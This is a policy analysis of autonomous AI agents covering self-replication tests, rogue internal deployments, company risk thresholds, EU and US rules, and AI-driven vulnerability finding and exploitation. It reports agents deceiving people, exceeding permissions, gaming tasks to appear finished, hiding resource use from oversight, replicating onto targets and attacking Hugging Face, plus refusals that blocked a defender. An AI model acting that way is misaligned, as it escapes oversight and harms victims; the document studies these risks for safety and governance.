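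One way to avoid both mistakes is to check how much help the researchers gave the agents and whether later tests removed any of it. The first Fudan agents stayed on one computer, the later ones received a login to another machine, and Palisade's had to break in. Each test removed some of the help earlier agents had received, which is better evidence of progress than a rising score on one fixed test. Palisade's agents still had a known target, suitable hardware and no opposition.

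### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent that works inside an AI company already has some of this help, because it runs on a strong model and has access to computing power without having to break in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start an unauthorised rogue deployment between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

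It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but could not have made a deployment highly robust against efforts to shut it down. According to Wiblin, an agent could have obtained roughly as much computing power as the employee it was working for had, and hidden this from casual oversight.

Wiblin explains why it is much easier for an agent to start than to last. To survive for weeks, an agent has to get a long series of things right without one catastrophic mistake. Its actions also leave traces in many different records, which all have to be consistent if anyone investigates. Agents did badly at this kind of work. When METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for avoiding detection, half of them effective, the models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

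The evidence on motive is mixed. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour and looked more at real incidents, which avoids some of the doubt about whether staged results apply to real use.

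METR had unusually good access for an outside group, including to the models' unedited reasoning, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. However, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and the companies could remove their own private information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it objected to these removals, but it stands by its conclusions.

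Until 2026, as Wiblin points out, people could argue that it hardly mattered whether an agent wanted to start a rogue deployment, because agents were too unreliable to succeed. Given METR's findings, that argument now works only for large or lasting deployments, and it depends partly on what companies do to stop them.

### How the judgment of February 2026 has held up

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, meaning a situation that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse. Over 100 experts contributed to their report, but it covers only evidence published before December 2025. The table compares its judgments with later findings.

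| Ability | Judgment in February 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising tests | Leading models were starting to do it reliably | Opus 4.6 identified 80% of tests |
| Operating alone for a long time | Not yet feasible | Agents attacked real systems in runs of 10 to 34 hours |
| Copying itself | Models could not reliably complete key steps, such as identity checks | Agents copied themselves onto easy targets without needing an identity check |
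| Surviving attempts to shut it down | Seen only in certain laboratory settings | METR found that agents could not make rogue deployments highly robust |

The judgment about long operation is now the most out of date. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's measure rose from about five hours to about a working week. The claim that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" is still true, but only for much longer tasks than before.

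The judgment about replication is out of date for easy targets but, as far as published tests show, still holds for well-defended ones. Bengio and colleagues described the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence as large, and no later test has demonstrated such persistence.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents than the small deployments METR had considered plausible. But OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, so it does not show that the agents could have survived a determined effort to stop them.

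In October, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) said that AI systems still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in the agents' written reasoning and in computer logs. This supports the February judgment on concealment, the ability that matters most for a lasting loss of control, but this weakness could disappear within a few model releases. METR planned to repeat its assessment of the companies in late 2026.

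## Thresholds in company frameworks and law

Under their published rules, leading AI companies are supposed to test what a model can do and use the results to decide whether to release it and how closely to guard it. The companies differ on which abilities should count, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their positions on autonomous replication.

### How a written threshold works

A written threshold specifies a capability, a test for it, a safety margin, and the protection a company must have in place once a model reaches it. The margin is there because models improve between tests and testers may miss some of their ability.

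Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had all four parts. It named autonomous replication as one capability. Anthropic (2026) describes the benchmark for autonomy as tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The margin was a factor of six in "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic also had to test again whenever effective compute grew fourfold, so a model that was a factor of six below the threshold at one test should still have been below it at the next.

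The protection was a set of security and deployment measures called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

The fixed margin lasted about a year. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. It replaced the number with informal estimates because it considered the science of testing too immature to support a precise figure.

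Companies sometimes treat a model as having reached a threshold before tests confirm it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking without definitive evidence. This approach will restrict some models unnecessarily, but it protects against tests that understate a model's ability.

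### The thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Autonomy | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
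| Anthropic | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely; could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress | No threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training; for novel weapons, replaces scarce experts |
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats |
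| Google DeepMind | Enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control; separate thresholds for AI research | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe expected harm |

The OpenAI entries are for its "High" level. At the "Critical" level above it, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

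Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to agents inside major AI companies. An AI agent run by a criminal would not meet this definition, however capable it was.

Of these thresholds, OpenAI's hacking threshold comes closest to describing an autonomous harmful agent, but its wording leaves much to interpretation. A model that can complete AISI's 32-step cyber range has automated a long operation. Because the network has no defenders, however, it is debatable whether the target was "reasonably hardened".

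Anthropic has no threshold for hacking ability, although most of the misuse it has reported in detail involves hacking. Its policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and it deals with other misuse under separate rules. Anthropic may therefore still have safeguards against hacking, but it has not said in this policy what level of hacking ability would require more of them.

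The required protections are also written in fairly general terms. For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises to keep filters at least as strong as its first ASL-3 filters, vet users who need exemptions, pay people who find ways around its safeguards, and secure the model's weights. For more capable models, it no longer lists specific controls because it found them too rigid. Instead, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

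### How replication left the list

Replication shows how a threshold can change while the ability it describes keeps improving.

| Date | Change in the rules | What models could do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes replication a trigger for ASL-3 | Agents completed only the easiest of METR's 12 tasks |
| October 2024 | Anthropic makes it a "checkpoint" | GPT-4o completed none of the full tasks in OpenAI's replication test |
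| April 2025 | OpenAI moves it from a tracked to a research category | The best model scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops it from its list of thresholds | Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, later copied a model onto an easy target in 81% of compliant runs |

Under the 2024 version, if a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them. Anthropic said it had chosen replication as a threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3.

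OpenAI tracks a capability only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It puts capabilities that don't yet meet these criteria in a research category and works on better tests and threat models for them. Its definition of dangerous replication leaves out harm that an agent causes through abilities OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that OpenAI's release decisions no longer depend on a model's ability to replicate.

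Good reasons support both decisions. Replication does not cause a catastrophe by itself, and an agent that copies itself to attack other people's networks should already trigger a hacking threshold, at least at OpenAI. When Anthropic weakened the rule in 2024, no model was close to triggering it, so the company was not trying to get a particular model past it.

The removal in 2026 is harder to defend. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, above the two-to-eight-hour range in the original benchmark, so the old threshold would have been relevant just as Anthropic removed it. The removal also left Anthropic relying on a threshold that is much harder to test, the one for automated AI research, which it had added in 2024 partly as an early warning of other dangers. A model now reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than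 five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation.

"Dramatically" here means doubling the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold requires two years of growth in one, or roughly an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and acknowledges that it has been difficult to make measurable.

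The July revision addresses a case in which AI speeds up research while other sources of progress slow down. If progress would fall to half its usual rate without AI, but AI kept it at the usual rate, AI would be doubling the pace of research. The threshold would still not be met, because the overall rate would not have risen. Anthropic uses this rule because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The rule could leave a very capable research agent below the threshold.

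### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

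Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model above the research threshold and clearly leads its competitors. It would delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its leading competitors' protections if all of them can make such an argument. Neither promise applies in a close race against less careful companies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

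In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of criticisms of Anthropic because it dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and the delay of Mythos.

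Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give something up for safety. But they don't replace the old commitment, because outsiders could check in advance what that commitment required.

Version 3 gives outsiders more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. But it must obtain a full external review only if the report covers a model above the research threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

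### METR's reviews and the problem with inability

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, raised its rating of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Among the limitations it lists are that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes or might change suddenly as models grow.

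In October, METR published its assessment of this part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

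The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

METR's other reviews in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that Opus 4.6 was incapable of such work.

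In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background information from Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

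The verdict stayed reassuring while the evidence for it got weaker. Outsiders also cannot check much of that evidence. METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

A safety claim based on a model's inability holds only for a limited time. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(7/3.6), or nearly four, in those seven months. A claim that was only narrowly true at the start would probably be false well before the next report. Anthropic reduces this problem by promising extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly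 more risk.

As models become more capable, safety also depends more on the other protections. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a certain disaster, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 30% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.03%. If the first chance rises to 50%, the risk rises to 1.5%, even though the model's motives and the monitoring haven't changed. To get back to 0.03%, the company would have to reduce the other two chances by a combined factor of 50.

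Anthropic's policy allows for this change. Under it, Anthropic accepts a simple argument based on limited capabilities while a risk is merely plausible, but expects to need monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence about the model's motives once the risk is harder to rule out. METR had less confidence in these protections. They would have to be ready before the argument based on limited capabilities fails, and nobody can predict exactly when that will happen. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

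### When the weights are public

A company that finds a problem with a closed model can still hold it back. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it. He said that without better safeguards, the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic did this without a written hacking threshold, so a company can act without one. But Amodei suggested that Anthropic would not hold back while competitors overtook it.

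A developer can also fix a closed model after release, but cannot recall published weights. The safety organisation Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that the developers can still fix these weaknesses.

A threshold can fully control only whether an open-weight model is published. The safety margin therefore has to cover what users might later get the model to do, as well as what it can do when tested. GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon, for example, more than tripled when it had a larger budget and second attempts. If an open-weight model could improve that much after release, its developer would need to set the limit for publishing at less than a third of the dangerous level.

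Some developers of open-weight models have published thresholds:

- OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to gpt-oss, including the worst-case training described earlier.
- Meta's 2025 framework covers hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It rules out releasing a model that reaches the "high" level and calls for stopping development at the "critical" level.
- Amazon, which released Ergo in December, published thresholds in 2025 for weapons, hacking and automated AI research.
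- The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI in 2025 that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross.

The leading open-weight models mostly come from other companies. In 2024, Z.ai, then named Zhipu AI, signed an international commitment in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, but it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test.

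### European and American rules

GovAI lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the regulations that built on company frameworks.

The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding either way. The safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations. The chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

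The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication as a possible cause. European rules therefore still require signatories to consider replication, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have removed it from their main thresholds. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including automated discovery of software flaws.

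For these risks, a signatory must define measurable risk levels, estimate when its models will reach the next one, and allow a safety margin. It must test the models, usually with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's control, the signatory must normally send the authorities a first report within five days.

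Under the Code, each company sets its own thresholds for hacking ability and autonomy, so two signatories could reach different decisions about equally capable models. But the Code adds an outside authority that can question those decisions. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that publishes a model's weights still has these duties if the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm. The Commission can order a company to stop offering a model in Europe, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

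SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Like the EU Code, SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds. Calvin criticised Anthropic for complying with such laws through a separate, weaker framework that has no binding rules about models it uses internally.

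Federal rules in the United States are looser. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare reported in October. The Next Web describes a cyber-risk review of certain closed models that reportedly does not yet cover open-weight ones. The details are hard to confirm because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

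Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. If the American framework leaves out open-weight models, the government could review a closed model's hacking ability before release, but an open-weight model of similar ability could be published four to seven months later without any review.

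## How defence changes what an agent must be able to do

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can make the model less capable. But the owners of the systems it might attack can raise the level of capability it needs to cause harm by improving their defences. If they neglect those defences, that level falls. Open-weight models lag closed ones by a few months, which gives owners time to prepare. In 2026, some large software companies used that time well, but many volunteer projects could not keep up.

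### Hard targets and neglected ones

Web browsers show how defences raise the threshold. A browser runs each website's code in a sandbox, a compartment that limits what an attacker can reach. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of the flaws AI found in Firefox were ways out of the sandbox. To take over the whole browser, an attacker would have to combine one of them with a separate flaw.

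An agent's chances of getting past each layer of defence multiply, as they do across the steps of a long task. An agent with a 50% chance at each of three layers gets through all three 12.5% of the time. To get through all three half the time, it would need a 79% chance at each.

Systems with old, well-known flaws are at the other extreme. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks target known flaws that companies have not yet patched. Companies often delay patching for good reasons, since they need to test updates to avoid crashes, and many updates require downtime. An agent can attack such a system without discovering anything new. In Anthropic's test incidents, guessing weak passwords and similar basic methods were enough to get into real companies.

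The same model can therefore be harmless to a bank and dangerous to a small clinic. Attackers can choose their targets, so the first serious harm will probably come when agents can breach the weakest targets worth attacking, well before they can breach an average one.

### How dangerous capabilities spread

A capability that only one company has at first does not stay exclusive for long. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. If a developer spends i dollars on training, the performance of its model is

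p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h is the amount of computation the money buys and f_a is the performance that the computation produces. Both improve over time, as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. As a result, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the "access effect"), and each developer gets more performance for the same money (the "performance effect").

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the cost of training a model with some dangerous skill fell as fast, a $100 million training run would cost $500,000 four years later.

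The developers that spend the most tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later at lower cost. The leaders usually stay ahead because the improvements that lower costs for others help them too. They can use their lead for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

Pilz and colleagues point out that even a better model may not help defenders in fields such as biotechnology, because attacking may be so much easier than defending. A developer that publishes its weights also lets everyone else use the model without paying to train it. This is one reason the measured lag in hacking is only months, whereas the image classifier took years to become cheap.

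### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI uses "preparation time" for much the same thing.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to follow the frontier can concentrate on the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping terrorists from getting help with an attack on a power grid is harder, because that level of help gets cheaper every year and the government would have to watch more and more people and machines. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to scrutinise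 anyone with a large enough plot of land.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, or researchers can forecast that date earlier. She acknowledges that defenders may still run out of time if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that are themselves trying to take control.

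The buffer protects a system only if its defenders finish their work in time. If they need one month to find a flaw, two to write a fix and three to install it everywhere, a five-month buffer leaves the last systems exposed for a month. Warning helps because defenders can hire people and speed up their updates in advance, although they cannot search for flaws with a model that does not exist yet.

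### Whether maintainers have kept up

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is the largest public test of this condition so far. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview and used its own models to search open-source software for flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, the limited release was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. The head start lasted about five months.

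Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of the project. The table compares the totals from November with those from May, which come from a copy saved by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
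| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between these dates, while the backlog tripled. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear it. Many of the reports are recent, which makes the 12% look worse than it is. But even if every patch had gone to a flaw reported by 22 May, maintainers would still have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The true figure could be higher only if Anthropic has since withdrawn many of the early reports.

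A bleaker count comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws lists 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers.

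Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 629 is the number of flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report, and 217 is the number marked "fixed" in the ledger. The number of patched flaws is the better measure of repairs. It was 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months, while the number marked "fixed" rose by only 15. On either count, though, most of the reported flaws are still open. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its own products.

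### Why finding is faster than fixing

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models find possible flaws faster than it can have people validate them. By November, the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic has sent thousands of reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for everything.

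This moves the work to people who may have even less time for it. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. A volunteer who trusts Claude's severity ratings would also have trouble deciding what to fix first. Where the ledger had ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

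AI does not yet write reliable fixes for difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities under various conditions. They counted a patch as successful if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. The models often closed only some of the routes or wrote code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six hard cases cannot show how the models would do on ordinary flaws, but serious and complex flaws like these matter most.

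Companies with their own security staff have done better, and their repairs do not appear in Anthropic's open-source totals. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release included over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. It also says that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February 2026, and that Mozilla delivered fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic chose these examples and had an incentive to pick favourable ones, but they suggest that an organisation can meet the condition if it can check reports quickly and push updates to its users.

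### How many flaws attackers use

Finding more flaws leads to more attacks only if attackers use them. VulnCheck counted 93,450 vulnerabilities from all sources published in 2026 by early November.

Even if attackers use only a small share of these flaws, the number they use can grow with the total. If they exploited 1%, for example, that would be about 930 flaws, and twice as many if the total doubled. The share also measures flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers use against thousands of companies counts the same as one they use once.

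VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and it doubts that the rest are of much use to them. The low rate could mean that the vulnerabilities are minor, or that the head start worked and defenders fixed them before attackers could use them. It therefore doesn't show whether Glasswing was overhyped or successful.

### When a fix helps attackers

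A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Users remain exposed until the update reaches them, a period known as the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to take scarce expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help.

Less than five months later, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, showed that an open-weight model could do similar work. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer if the victim only opened a web page.

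Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so a newcomer's first attack might cost much more. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

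Firefox's defences made the task harder. Attacks on the most recent versions could not rely on a published fix alone and also needed a flaw that nobody had made public. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome, costing around $100,000, all failed. Ament and colleagues warn that these failures are not strong evidence that Chrome would resist a better model or more skilful instructions.

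The main lesson for defenders is that a few days can matter as much as a few months. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If each fix goes into the next weekly release and attackers need two days to turn a published fix into an exploit, about five in seven fixes leave users exposed, because they are published more than two days before the release. If attackers need only 12 hours, the share rises to 93%. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver, and delivering them faster. They make no claim about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more overall.

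Most software updates reach users much more slowly than browser updates do. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, reports that the researchers were especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. Digital Today cites a Google report in which attackers needed only 20 hours to use one newly disclosed flaw and less than ten to use another. Glasswing could make this problem worse, because each public fix gives attackers a clue for targeting people who have not installed it.

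### Withholding or publishing the weights

If defenders often miss the deadline, one response is to keep the weights of sufficiently dangerous models private. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". According to The Next Web, he argues that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can easily release it later, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

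The safeguards on open-weight models give little reason to relax this view. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but Ament and colleagues also met no resistance.

Withholding a model no longer protects anyone once another developer publishes an equally capable one. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Withholding therefore gives defenders more time only while every developer at that level does the same. The case for withholding is strongest in fields where defence is slow or nearly impossible, as it may be in biology.

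Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends open release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading US models had blocked the request. Delangue says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated.

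Z.ai makes a similar argument for smaller defenders. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wants advanced defensive tools to be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. AISI adds that defenders can run an open-weight model without sending sensitive data to its developer, and that nobody can change or withdraw the model while they depend on it.

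The Hugging Face case is good evidence that refusals can hurt victims, because a company under attack needs help within hours and cannot wait for a developer to check its identity. But it does not show that open release is the only remedy. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give approved security researchers access with fewer restrictions, and a company could join one before an attack. Open models are also less helpful for repairing software, since the maintainers in Glasswing already had more reports than they could handle.

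### Releasing in stages and preparing for attacks

A developer can also give defenders access before publishing the weights, which preserves most of the benefits of openness. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access during the two-week delay before it published the weights.

Two weeks is far too short for most repairs. Six weeks after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A staged release would do more good if its length depended on how many of the serious flaws defenders had fixed, but a developer that waits for repairs risks losing customers to one that releases sooner.

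Toner would put most of the effort into resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt and treats it as a complement to limits on AI capabilities. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive tools, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she suggests measures such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

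These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and many also work against attackers who use no AI. They can limit the damage even when an attack succeeds. The agent in the JADEPUFFER case destroyed its victim's data without keeping a key, but a company with a separate backup could have restored its data. But resilience depends on thousands of organisations acting, and those with the weakest defences usually have the least money and staff.

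AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety but that several could meaningfully reduce the risk, "especially in combination". For example, suppose defenders need nine months to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix, but the lag gives them only five. Delaying the open release by a month, starting preparations a month early and cutting the work to seven months would together be just enough. Each measure alone would leave systems exposed for at least two months.

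No buffer is long enough to patch a device whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. Its owner can only replace or disconnect it, and owners of cheap television boxes and old routers rarely know that they should.
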